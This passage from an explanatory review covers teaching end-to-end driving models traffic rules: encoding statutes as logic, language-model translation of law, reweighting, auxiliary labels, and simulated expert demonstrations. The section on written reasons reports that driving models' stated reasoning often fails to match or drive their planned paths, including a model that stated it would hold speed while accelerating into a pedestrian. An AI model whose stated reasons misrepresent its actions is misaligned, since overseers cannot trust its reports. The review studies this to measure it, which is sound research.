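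Esterle and colleagues addressed the same problem by reporting violations both as a share of all recorded time and as a share of the time when the rule applied. On merging roads in Germany and China, about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind, but the share of all recorded time was close to zero because a lane change counts for only an instant. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front for about 8% of the time in the German recordings and 4% in the Chinese ones. These figures can't be compared directly with the motorway result, where a vehicle counts as a violator if it gets too close even once. A developer who uses a check to filter clips also has to choose between rejecting a whole drive and cutting out the bad seconds.

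### Vague words

Courts sometimes supply a number that a statute leaves out. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being passed, and a court put the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for them too.

More often, researchers have to choose a number themselves. On a German motorway, drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, but the law does not define "dense". Esterle and colleagues require at least eight vehicles within 20 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues accept a queue in which at least three vehicles ahead are moving at 60 km/h or less, provided the passing driver is less than 20 km/h faster. If a long line of cars is moving at 50 km/h with 25 metres between them, a driver who passes on the right at 60 km/h breaks the law under the first check but not the second.

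Experts usually set the thresholds. This makes verdicts repeatable and gives critics a specific number to dispute, though a court could still disagree with it. Running the check with several values is a sensible precaution because it shows how much the exact threshold matters. If the number of drives counted as lawful changes a lot, lawyers should review the drives whose verdicts change.

The best threshold also depends on what the check is for. A developer filtering plentiful training footage can set strict limits, because losing some lawful clips does little harm. In a test, the same limits would count some of the model's lawful driving as violations.

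### Exceptions

Esterle and colleagues write exceptions into the "if" part of the rule. Their ban on passing on the right applies only if the driver is not in an acceleration lane, in a lane that is splitting off, in dense traffic, or on a non-motorway road in a built-up area. This works when the law lists its exceptions and the computer can detect them from the map or sensors.

A police officer waving traffic through a stop sign is harder to include, because the program has to recognise the officer and interpret the gesture. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the driver has a clear view of the junction, and they leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police signals. Their check would therefore fail a driver who correctly obeyed the officer. Using it to filter training data would remove many of the clips that could teach a model to follow an officer's signals.

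Some traffic rules have no complete list of exceptions. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty rules that German courts derived about the solid white line. One allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases". Another forbids crossing it to get around a car that has stopped to turn left, but this does not settle whether a driver may cross it to pass a broken-down van. A programmer could write a separate exception for the van, but somebody would still have to decide how long the van must have been standing there before the exception applies.

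Human review is the practical way to handle cases like these. A program can check ordinary drives and send a person any clip in which somebody is directing traffic or an obstacle blocks the lane. The reviewers' workload depends on how common such clips are and how reliably the program finds them. If the program fails to detect an officer directing traffic, it won't send that clip for review.

### When rules conflict

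Two correct formulas can contradict each other. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way over traffic joining it. But where a lane ends, the "zipper merge" rule requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether the zipper merge is an exception to right of way, and that courts often split the blame after a collision. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes combining formalised rules in advance to find such conflicts.

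When rules conflict, the program needs a way to decide which takes priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, each with a measure of how badly a possible outcome violates it. If the order is strict, the program compares two paths on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) is a more recent paper on planning with ranked violations.

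Ranking works well when one rule is clearly more important than another, as avoiding a collision is than staying in lane. It works less well for the broken-down van. If avoiding collisions ranks first, respecting the solid line second and making progress third, the car waits behind the van indefinitely, because waiting violates neither of the top two rules. If progress ranks above the line, the car gets past the van, but it will also cross the line to save a few seconds behind a slow cyclist. Neither order gives sensible behaviour in both situations, so the rule about the line still needs an exception for a blocked lane.

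### Can language models do the translation?

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and every country has its own laws. Zin and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4.1 to translate their twenty solid-line rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their prompt told the model to identify who must do what and when, describe the scene, write the logic and explain it. With this prompt, the model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. It got 12 right when it translated the rules directly after seeing 19 examples, and 11 when it was given the rules in simplified, semi-formal English.

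The staged prompt's lead of three rules out of twenty is weak evidence that it works better, and it failed on a parking rule that both simpler methods got right. The types of error are more informative. The model produced a condition called "safe distance" without defining a distance. It tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. It handled many "unless" clauses correctly but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules took priority. Human translators face much the same problems, but they are more likely to notice a missing number.

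Results on general instructions are better. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) reports 94% to 99% correct translations into temporal logic, depending on the target its users set. Its system asks a person for help when it is unsure, which happened in fewer than 0.4% of cases. Traffic law is probably harder. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell as the text got longer and the formulas got larger and more deeply nested, and even the stop-sign rule has three layers of time operators. In the same study, average success rose by about ten percentage points after people corrected the wording of 29.3% of the test sentences, but a developer cannot reword a statute so freely.

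Some mistranslations are also hard to notice. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which covers general engineering requirements, the most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, with 32 instances. Another 23 errors produced formulas that could be true even when the system had violated the requirement. A traffic check with that fault would pass unlawful drives, so a low violation rate could be mistaken for good driving.

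Reviewers can catch such faults by running each formula on drives where they already know whether the car broke the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues built scenarios by hand for all their intersection rules, including one in which a car runs a red light, because recorded traffic may not contain every situation. This happened in the motorway study, where every vehicle passed the checks for U-turns and illegal stopping. No vehicle in the recordings had made a U-turn or stopped, so the result could not show whether those checks would detect a violation.

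## Which recorded drives should be kept, weighted and labelled?

A rule check can sort recorded drives into lawful and unlawful ones, but a developer still has to decide what to do with each group. Suppose a fleet has recorded 100 passes of one stop sign with no other traffic. In 95 of them the driver rolls over the line at 8 km/h, and in the other five the driver stops. The camera images don't show beforehand whether the driver will stop.

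As before, a model trained on squared error plans the average speed, here 7.6 km/h. The developer could try reweighting, which means making some examples count more in the training loss. If each full stop counts $w$ times, the speed that minimises the loss is

$$
\hat v(w)=\frac{95\times 8+5w\times 0}{95+5w}=\frac{760}{95+5w}\ \text{km/h}.
$$

At $w=19$ the five stops together count as much as the 95 rolling passes, and the model still crosses at 4 km/h. Getting below 0.1 metres per second, the German check's threshold for standing still, would take a weight of about 400. The five clips would then supply about 95% of the training signal for this sign, so anything else in them, such as a wet road or a parked van, would be heavily weighted too. No weight brings the speed to exactly zero, but removing the 95 rolling passes does, as does correcting them by replacing each recorded path with one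 that stops.

If the loss uses absolute error instead of squared error, the best prediction becomes the weighted median, so the model crosses at the full 8 km/h when $w$ is below 19 and stops when $w$ is above 19.

A model that predicts several possible paths, such as a diffusion model, would give stopping a probability of 5%. If the car samples a path according to these probabilities, a weight of 19 on full stops makes it stop half the time, and a weight of nearly 1,900 makes it stop 99% of the time. If the car always takes the most probable path, it always rolls through when the weight is below 19 and always stops when the weight is above 19. Some planners instead propose many candidate paths, and a separate scoring module selects one. The data then need only enough full stops for one to appear among the candidates, and whether the car obeys the sign depends on the scoring.

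### What a filter throws away

Filtering out drives with rolling stops gets the average behaviour right but discards most of the footage. Drivers who rolled through the stop may have approached the junction well and driven sensibly afterwards, so it is better to cut the seconds around the stop line than to delete the whole drive. The developer should also check that some of the remaining stops were at empty junctions, because if none were, the filter has removed every example of an empty junction.

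Correcting the path keeps the footage, but the car never stopped on these approaches, so there are no images from a car standing at the line. The corrected clips can teach a model to brake but not to wait and set off again. Sudhakar and colleagues describe stopping well but failing to resume as one of two recurring failures of plain behaviour cloning, along with braking late or too gently. A model would have to learn to wait and set off from recordings of genuine stops.

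Even a large number of lawful demonstrations may not be enough to teach a model road rules. In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, Klingner, Müller and colleagues trained the same model on about 100,000, 167,000 and 228,000 images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The images were recorded from the driving of a program with access to the simulator's exact state. Between the smallest and largest datasets, the model's rate of running red lights fell by 46%, mostly after the first increase in data, but it was still two and a half times the program's own rate. The model's stop-sign violations showed no clear trend. The program committed none in the same tests, so its recordings presumably contained none either. Klingner and colleagues suggest that the model may need additional training signals to learn lights and signs.

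### Planning the coverage

Ordinary driving contains too little of some things, and a simulator lets a developer collect them on purpose. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, started from a flaw in the simulator's autopilot: it chooses at random where to go at a junction, so turns are rare and nobody controls how many there are. His collection program makes the number of turns a design choice. For every starting point on the map it does the following:

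1. It follows the lane ahead for up to 80 metres until the lane branches.
2. It labels each branch left, right or straight, according to whether the heading changes by more than 25 degrees.
3. It places the car slightly off its normal position, by up to 25 centimetres sideways and 3 degrees of heading.
4. It lets the autopilot drive for 30 seconds.
5. It works out from the car's heading which manoeuvre the autopilot actually made.
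6. It keeps the recording only if that manoeuvre is possible there and its quota is not yet full. Otherwise it tries again, up to 20 times.

Step 6, a filter that selects for variety, produced 448 recordings, each with a verified manoeuvre attached. But when Kieto cut them into the quarter-second windows that the network trains on, 89% of the windows showed straight driving, 6% left turns and 5% right turns. A 30-second recording of a turn is mostly driving up to the junction and away from it. After the full training run, the error on validation windows was still more than twice as high for turns as for straight driving.

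The same approach would suit traffic rules. A developer could list every stop sign on a map, set quotas for day and night approaches with and without cross traffic, and use a rule check in step 5. Kieto's result is a reason to count examples in the units that enter the loss, because a hundred lawful stops may amount to only a few minutes of relevant footage.

A model would not learn traffic rules from his own data, because the autopilot ignored lights and signs during collection and there was no other traffic. He saw the trained network drive for hours without a collision, but he did not log the runs as a benchmark and describes the result as an observation rather than a measurement.

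### Weighting the braking, labelling the light

Sudhakar and colleagues combined reweighting with auxiliary labels, which the network learns to predict in addition to the path. Both use information the developer already has, so nobody needs to annotate clips by hand.

The weights come from the recorded path. A program calculates the driver's speed and acceleration over the next few seconds and looks for six kinds of event:

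| Braking | Setting off |
|---|---|
| At least 0.5 s of braking harder than 1.5 m/s² | Car at a standstill, then sustained acceleration |
| Any moment of braking harder than 3.0 m/s² | Any moment of acceleration above 2.5 m/s² |
| Moving car loses more than 30% of its speed | Speed rises by more than 2 m/s |

Each event has a weight, larger for rarer events. Hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of frames and a launch from rest in about 2.8%. If several braking events occur in one clip, the clip gets the largest of their weights, and the same goes for setting off. The program multiplies the two results and limits the product to between 1 and 15:

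$$
w_i=\operatorname{clip}\big(w_i^{\text{brake}}\times w_i^{\text{launch}},\,1,\,15\big).
$$

With the symbols of the earlier loss formula, training then minimises the weighted average

$$
\mathcal{L}_w=\frac{\sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}\,w_i\,\ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}\,w_i}.
$$

The weights appear in the denominator too, so raising them doesn't increase the whole loss, which would act like a larger step size. In a batch of 100 equally long clips where two have a weight of 15 and the rest have a weight of 1, those two account for 30/128 of the total weight, or 23% instead of 2%. The other 98 each count for about a fifth less than before.

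These weights depend on how the car moves, not on whether the driver obeyed a rule. If all 100 drivers in the stop-sign example approach at 36 km/h, slowing to 8 km/h over a given distance takes almost as much braking as stopping completely. Rolling and stopping drivers therefore trigger nearly the same events and get nearly the same weight, so the average stays near 7.6 km/h. Even if only the full stops were weighted up to the limit of 15, the average would still be about 4.5 km/h. This kind of reweighting can help a model brake on time, but it can't favour lawful braking over unlawful braking.

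The auxiliary labels supply the information about the rule. The car's existing perception software reports whether a traffic light governs the lane and whether it is red or green. The label has no value for yellow, where the decision is hardest. The software also reports whether there is a stop line within 40 metres, and its distance and angle. The developers add three blank slots to the network's input sequence, and the language model at the network's centre fills them with information from the rest of the scene. A small extra network has to recover the labels from those slots alone, and its errors are added to the training loss. The path planner can read the same slots.

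Sudhakar and colleagues trained four versions of the model on the same data, with each method on or off. The table gives their results. "Overshoot" means the planned path crosses the stop line at a red light where the driver stayed behind it. "False stop" means the planned speed drops below 1 metre per second at a green light where the driver carried on. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the driver's path over three seconds.

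| Version | Red-light overshoot | Green-light false stop | Speed error at the line | Path error near lights | Path error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s | 0.274 m | 0.268 m |
| Weights only | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.264 m | 0.259 m |
| Labels only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s | 0.255 m | 0.252 m |
| Both | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s | 0.247 m | 0.241 m |

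The gain at red lights is small. The full method prevents about five overshoots per 1,000 eligible cases and leaves 68. At green lights, it adds seven false stops per 1,000, which annoy passengers and risk rear-end collisions. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of case arises and how serious the errors are, since an overshoot could be ten centimetres or a whole junction. The paper gives no uncertainty ranges, so a difference of half a percentage point might not appear again in a second training run.

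How much the model learned about lights is also unclear. Path error fell by about 10% both near lights and elsewhere, so that improvement looks general. Overshoot fell just as much with the labels alone, but tests of the weights-only version are missing, so the effects of labels and weights can't be cleanly compared. Sudhakar and colleagues suspect that the labels make the model more cautious, because false stops rose most in the labels-only version. They propose giving extra weight to launches at green lights.

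The network did learn the labels. On unseen frames, it matched the perception software 95% of the time on whether a light was present and about 94% of the time on its colour, though its distance to the stop line was off by about 2.5 metres on average. This doesn't prove that the planned path depends on what it learned. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes between a network that may lack the visual evidence and one that may contain it without the evidence affecting the path, which driving tests tend to conflate. Changing the contents of the slots and measuring how the path moves would help tell these two cases apart.

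These tests were all open-loop, so they don't show whether a car that replans many times a second would correct a planned overshoot before reaching the line. The full method, trained on three quarters of the data, beat the plain model trained on all of it in overshoot, speed at the line and path error, but not in false stops. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that their method cannot produce a behaviour missing from the recordings, so it still depends on careful data collection.

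### Signs, and the lanes they govern

Where the Qualcomm model learned about lights and stop lines, Zhang and colleagues added road signs and tested the idea on six different planners. They had to create many of the labels first. For NAVSIM, which has none, they trained a detector on OpenLane-V2, a dataset with boxes drawn around traffic lights in four states and nine types of sign. They ran it on the front-camera images and estimated how far away each detected object was, so that each label gives a type and a position in three dimensions. The added training loss has a part for each:

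$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}+\sum_k \lambda_k\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}^{(k)}+\lambda_{\text{TE}}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{position}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{type}}\big).
$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ is the usual loss for the path, the sum covers any extra tasks the planner already had, such as detecting cars, and each $\lambda$ sets how much its task counts.

A sign is useful to a driving model only when linked to the lane it governs. OpenLane-V2 records these links in a table with a row for each lane and a column for each light or sign. An entry is 1 if the light or sign applies to the lane and 0 if it doesn't. A second table records which lanes lead into which. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict both tables. Their program looks up the car's lane in them and describes it in a sentence, for instance that a green light and a no-right-turn sign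 control the lane and that it leads straight on. A language encoder turns the sentence into numbers for the planner.

Giving a planner the signs for irrelevant lanes seems to be worse than giving it no signs. In open-loop testing on nuScenes, a planner called VAD had an average collision rate of 0.22%. The rate rose to 0.50% when Zhang and colleagues gave VAD the signs and connections for every lane in view. When they gave it this information for only the car's own lane, the rate was 0.16% to 0.23%, depending on how they encoded it.

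The method improved the headline result for every planner:

| Benchmark and measure | Planner | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, path error in metres (lower is better) | VAD | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| | ORION | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| NAVSIM, first version, score | LTF | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| | DiffusionDrive | 86.0 | 87.7 |
| | DrivoR | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| NAVSIM, second version, score | LTF | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| | DiffusionDrive | 29.4 | 32.7 |
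| | DrivoR | 48.3 | 51.8 |
| Bench2Drive, closed-loop driving score | VAD | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| | DriveTransformer | 63.5 | 68.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of roughly ten points on the second version of NAVSIM, but part of that comes from extra simulated training data. The labels alone add three to four points.

The traffic-light component of the second version of NAVSIM changed little. In the first stage of the test, it was already between 99.3% and 100% and rose by at most 0.3 points. In the second stage, it rose by 0.9 points for one planner and 0.7 for another, and fell slightly for the third. More of the improvement came from avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface. These results are not evidence that the planners learned to obey lights, because a component so close to 100% has almost no room to rise.

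Some of the benefit may not come from signs. When Zhang and colleagues gave the LTF planner a general depth map that did not identify signs or lights, its score rose by 2.6 points, compared with 3.8 for the full method. When they kept the positions of signs and lights but removed their types, the gain fell to 1.1 points. With traffic lights but no signs, it was 1.6. The meaning of the signs therefore appears to matter, though confirming differences this small would take repeated training runs.

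Adding labels carelessly can make a planner worse. When Zhang and colleagues treated signs as one more category on the planner's internal map, the LTF score fell from 25.1 to 24.3, because signs cover so little of that map that the background dominated the training. They fixed this with a separate output for signs and a loss that gives more weight to hard examples.

The Bench2Drive result is the strongest evidence for the method because it comes from a closed-loop test. Both planners also became less efficient, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a correction of overly aggressive driving. That is plausible, since waiting at red lights slows a car down, but the planners could also have lost efficiency by hesitating at green lights. Counting offences for each rule would distinguish these explanations better than an overall driving score.

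### Written reasons

Recorded paths don't include the driver's reasons, so developers of vision-language-action models attach a note to each training clip, such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". They train the model to write a similar note before it plans a path. People or other models usually write the training notes afterwards, and these notes can include knowledge of what happens later in the clip.

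A note helps only if the model's planned path depends on it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested this by generating notes for nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, and training models with various inputs missing. Leaving out the notes changed the planning scores only slightly, but leaving out the car's own motion and the navigation information lowered them sharply. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

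Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four trained models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasoning about a scene, edited the text, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model plan a path from the edited version. Because any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

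In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the decision moved the path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning had an average effect of about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots had an effect of about 16%. Those two models' outputs apparently depend on having some text in the slot, but only slightly on its content.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. AutoVLA went in the direction it stated in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly under half. The test may be too harsh on Alpamayo, which often writes about small nudges within a lane. It checks which side of the car the path ends on, so a nudge to the right on a road that bends left could count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's text describes the path well even though changing the text hardly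 affects the path, so a match doesn't show that the text determines the path. The text and the path probably both follow from the same view of the scene.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between the reasoning text and the path. In its tests, models given contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as one for emergency braking and one for hard acceleration, produced nearly identical paths as long as they had either camera images or the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5, the model in which Manalu and colleagues found the largest influence. The two studies used different edits and measures, so it isn't clear which result is more accurate, but in both the text matters far less than the images.

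A model whose stated decisions match its planned paths will not necessarily drive better. *Commit2Drive* (2026) examines a model called MindDrive on two simulated routes. Its stated decision differed from its planned path in 94% of frames on one route and 44% on the other. In one case, MindDrive detected a pedestrian and its stated decision was to hold its speed, but its planned path accelerated, and it hit the pedestrian 0.8 seconds later. *Commit2Drive* proposes a model in which each decision produces its own path, so the two must match. On the same two routes, both models finished with one collision and a score of 60.

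None of these experiments focused on traffic rules. They mostly tested directions, speeds and obstacles, so a note such as "stop because the sign requires it" might work better or worse. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, calls for tests that change the reasoning and measure the effect on closed-loop driving. A developer who pays for notes about stop signs should run that kind of test before concluding that the notes work.

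### Driving-theory questions

Researchers have tried teaching models from driver handbooks, which learners study before they drive. For *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) collected the official handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from the handbooks, and people checked the questions. The resulting dataset, DriveQA, has 26,000 text questions and 448,000 image questions, covering 220 signs and right of way at junctions.

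Models can learn this material. Llama-3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, answered 61% of the text questions correctly when it could reason step by step and consult passages from the handbooks. After training on DriveQA, it answered 88% correctly. Its score on junctions rose from 69% to 92%, but questions about speed and distance limits remained harder, at 73%. Training also raised one small model's score on the image questions from 42% to 87%.

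The effect on driving was much smaller. Wei and colleagues tested path planning on nuScenes with two models that had not trained on driving paths. Training on DriveQA reduced the average error from 2.98 to 2.91 metres for one model and from 3.06 to 2.71 metres for the other. These errors are several times larger than those of the specialised planners that Zhang and colleagues tested. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that nuScenes has few signs and little activity, so a slightly smaller distance from the recorded path is almost no evidence of whether a model obeys a sign it has read about. A direct test would leave one sign out of the driving data, teach it to some models only through text, and compare how often those models and the others obey it in simulation.

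Results on another dataset, BDD-OIA, suggest that theory questions help slightly when added to examples of what to do on the road, but can't replace them. In BDD-OIA, a model has to choose suitable actions for a road scene and explain them. Training only on DriveQA's theory questions cut the overall score for choosing actions from 0.55 to 0.41 out of 1. Training on BDD-OIA's own examples raised it to 0.71, and training on both raised it to 0.73.

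In their abstract, Wei and colleagues say they demonstrate that models can internalise traffic knowledge from text, but they conclude that current models lack the ability to apply such knowledge effectively in decisions. The small gains in planning fit the conclusion better. Theory questions take so little effort to add that they are worth including, but the driving data still has to include the full stops at empty junctions.

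## Can a program that follows the rules supply the demonstrations?

A developer can use a simulator to record thousands of full stops at empty junctions. The usual method is to write a driving program, let it drive a car with virtual cameras through simulated streets, and train the network on the recordings. The program doesn't have to recognise a red light in an image, because it gets the colour of every light and the position of every car directly from the simulator. The CARLA recordings in Klingner and colleagues' experiment came from a program of this kind.

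### From simulator state to training clip

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe how PDM-Lite, an open-source expert for CARLA, decides what to do:

1. It computes a dense path along the lanes to the next points on its route. If it has to leave its lane, for instance to get round roadworks, it shifts a stretch of the path sideways.
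2. It predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, assuming that they keep steering and accelerating as they are now.
3. It picks out the road user it has to follow and calculates a target speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe gap.
4. It works out where its own car would be at each moment if it drove at that speed.
5. If its car would overlap with another road user, it sets the target speed to zero.
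6. It converts the path and target speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Meanwhile, the simulator records what the car's cameras and laser scanner would pick up. The expert's path and target speed become the training targets, and the simulator also provides auxiliary labels, such as the position of every pedestrian, without extra work.

If the developer decides that a proper stop lasts three seconds, they can change one number and record again to get a consistent set of such stops. Rare events are no harder to record than common ones. CARLA's newer test routes contain 38 types of difficult scenario, and Zimmerlin and colleagues recorded 50 short routes for each type available in their training town. A simulated car can also overrun a stop line without endangering anybody, so an expert can demonstrate what to do next.

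Programmed experts still make mistakes. PDM-Lite completed 92% of Bench2Drive's 220 short routes without an infraction, and 94% of those in the traffic-sign category, so its recordings also need a rule check. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) kept only successful drives from their simulator of Parma, about 35 hours in all. They define success as reaching the destination, and failure as leaving the route, running out of time or colliding. This filter would keep a drive in which the expert ran a red light if it still arrived safely.

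### Why later braking taught better

By default, PDM-Lite slows down when a pedestrian is about to enter its path, even if a parked vehicle still hides them. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted the settings so that it braked later and harder, stopping about 4 metres from the pedestrian, who was visible by then. PDM-Lite hit pedestrians no more often after the change, and networks trained on its new recordings hit about a quarter as many as networks trained on recordings of the original version.

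Zimmerlin and colleagues think that in the new recordings, a pedestrian directly ahead gave the network a clear cue to brake. With the earlier recordings, it had to learn from many situations in which a pedestrian might appear. Passengers would probably prefer the expert that brakes early, and a developer comparing the two experts' collision rates would have had no reason to change anything.

The same study tested a common form of reweighting. The network chose among eight target speeds, from 0 to 20 metres per second, and the usual practice was to give rarer speeds more weight. Zero was the most common target, so its weight was 0.29, compared with 4.43 for 13.89 metres per second. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 out of 100.

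A target speed of zero was common partly because cars wait a long time at red lights, and training requires few of those frames. But the target is also zero while the car brakes for a stop sign or a pedestrian. If a car brakes for two seconds and then waits for thirty, all 32 seconds get the same low weight, including the two seconds of braking, which matter most. The Qualcomm weights described earlier avoid this by singling out braking and setting off rather than a particular speed.

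Selecting frames where the target changed worked better. Zimmerlin and colleagues kept a frame if the target speed had changed by more than 0.1 metres per second since the previous frame, or if the direction to any point on the path had changed by more than half a degree. They added a random 14% of the remaining frames, which left 51% of the dataset, and trained for twice as many passes. The score on CARLA's official test rose from 5.2 to 5.6. This suggests that about half the frames were redundant, but it isn't evidence of an improvement, because the scores of identical models differed by more than a point between submissions.

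A network trained on PDM-Lite's recordings completed 82% of Bench2Drive's traffic-sign routes without an infraction. The best earlier model in the comparison, which had learned from a different expert, completed 56%. Zimmerlin and colleagues credit part of their overall lead to PDM-Lite's better driving, although the networks also differed.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

A person in the driving seat sees roughly what a car's cameras see. A programmed expert can see through a parked van, and the network has to copy its actions without that information. With enough data, the best a cloned network can do is

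$$
\pi^*(a\mid o)=\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,\pi_E(a\mid s),
$$

where $o$ is the camera view, $s$ is a possible true state of the scene, $P(s\mid o)$ is how often that state lies behind that view in the data, and $\pi_E(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in it. In other words, the network learns the expert's average behaviour over all the situations that look alike.

Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind the van in one pass out of 50. The expert slows to 2 metres per second on that pass and drives the other 49 at 10. The views are identical, so a network trained on squared error plans the average, 9.84 metres per second, every time. When a pedestrian steps out, the car is travelling at almost full speed, but in every training example with a pedestrian at that spot, it had already slowed down. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw a failure of this kind at night, when a pedestrian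 became visible only in the headlights and the network didn't brake in time.

This mismatch can also make a traffic rule impossible to learn, no matter how many correct demonstrations the training data contains. One CARLA scenario requires the car to let an emergency vehicle pass from behind. The network in the same study had no rear camera, and its laser scanner could not distinguish an ambulance from any other vehicle.

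In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rebuilt PDM-Lite to reduce the mismatch between what the expert knows and what the learner can see. Their expert ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, accounts for darkness and weather when deciding what is visible, and responds only to traffic lights that the cameras can see. It also relies less on the simulator's exact measurements. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it predicts no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning.

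The same network was then trained on the same amount of driving by each expert. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. For example, hitting a pedestrian halves the score, and running a red light cuts it by 30%.

| Version | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert's recordings | 22.5 | 83.6 |
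| Recordings by the restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Also a change in how the network uses the route | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Also three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Also more data, a wider camera view and radar | 62 | 95.2 |
| The restricted expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The second row shows the effect of changing the expert alone. Each score is an average over three trained networks, and the gain of 11.5 points on the longer routes is much larger than the variation between them. The gain is larger on these routes partly because penalties multiply over a longer drive. Nguyen and colleagues made all the changes to the expert together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the traffic-light change contributed. The restricted expert, which is easier to copy, also drove about as well as the original.

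The next two rows cover a related mismatch, in which the expert follows a detailed route but the original network received only a single point to aim for. When that point was in the next lane, the network sometimes steered straight toward it without accounting for the traffic in between.

The treatment of speed limits is less reassuring. The network does not receive the limit as an input, and signs come into view only occasionally, so Nguyen and colleagues cap the expert's speed at the lower of the posted limit and the typical speed of nearby vehicles. This keeps the demonstrations lawful and gives the network a visible cue, the speed of the other cars. But if the simulated traffic keeps to the limit, the network can do well by matching the traffic's speed, and a network that learned to do this would speed on the Phoenix and San Francisco streets where a third to a half of drivers did.

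### Experts in reconstructed streets

CARLA's streets are computer graphics. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead placed experts in reconstructions of real streets, starting from about 100,000 recorded scenes in NAVSIM's training set. It used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can render it from positions where the camera never was.

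Their program first moves the car off its recorded path, by up to 20 metres along the road and 2 metres to the side. The car may now be drifting out of its lane or closing in on another vehicle. An expert plans a path from there, the surrounding cars respond through the Intelligent Driver Model, and the program renders the camera images. It discards plans that hit something, leave the road or break the traffic rules it checks. The remaining plans become recovery demonstrations, which show how to get out of situations that human drivers rarely enter.

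Tian and colleagues compared two experts for supplying demonstrations. The first searches real driving data for a path that would bring the car back to where the human driver ended up. The second, PDM-Closed, is a hand-written planner that has access to the true state of the scene and need not return to the recorded path. Models usually learned more from PDM-Closed, and its advantage grew with the amount of data. The first expert's paths were less varied, but models could learn more from them when there was little data, probably because those paths resembled real ones.

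On the hard test in NAVSIM's second version, adding PDM-Closed's demonstrations to the real recordings raised the LTF planner's score from 24.4 to 30.2 and DiffusionDrive's from 27.5 to 32.6. The paper's largest gain, 8.6 points, came from a planner that learned from scores in the simulated scenes instead of demonstrated paths.

The networks apparently learned some of the expert's faults too. In the second stage of the hard test, PDM-Closed scores only 25.4 out of 100 for extended comfort. After the networks were trained on its demonstrations, LTF's score fell from 70.6 to 42.9 and DiffusionDrive's from 72.8 to 31.9. A developer who cares about good driving as well as safe driving would want a smoother expert.

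Traffic-light compliance hardly changed, since both planners already scored above 98%. The method is also unlikely to teach a car what to do after overrunning a red light. Tian and colleagues use a displaced path only if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that includes traffic-light compliance as a multiplier, so a path that runs the light should score zero and be excluded. To record that recovery, a developer would have to apply the filter only to what the expert does after the deliberate mistake.

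### Teachers trained by reward

A developer can also let the expert learn by trial and error. In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at Xiaomi's electric-car business trained a teacher from scratch with reinforcement learning, in simulated scenes based on 922,703 recorded ones. The teacher sees the exact positions of other road users, the map and the traffic lights. At each step $t$ it receives the reward

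$$
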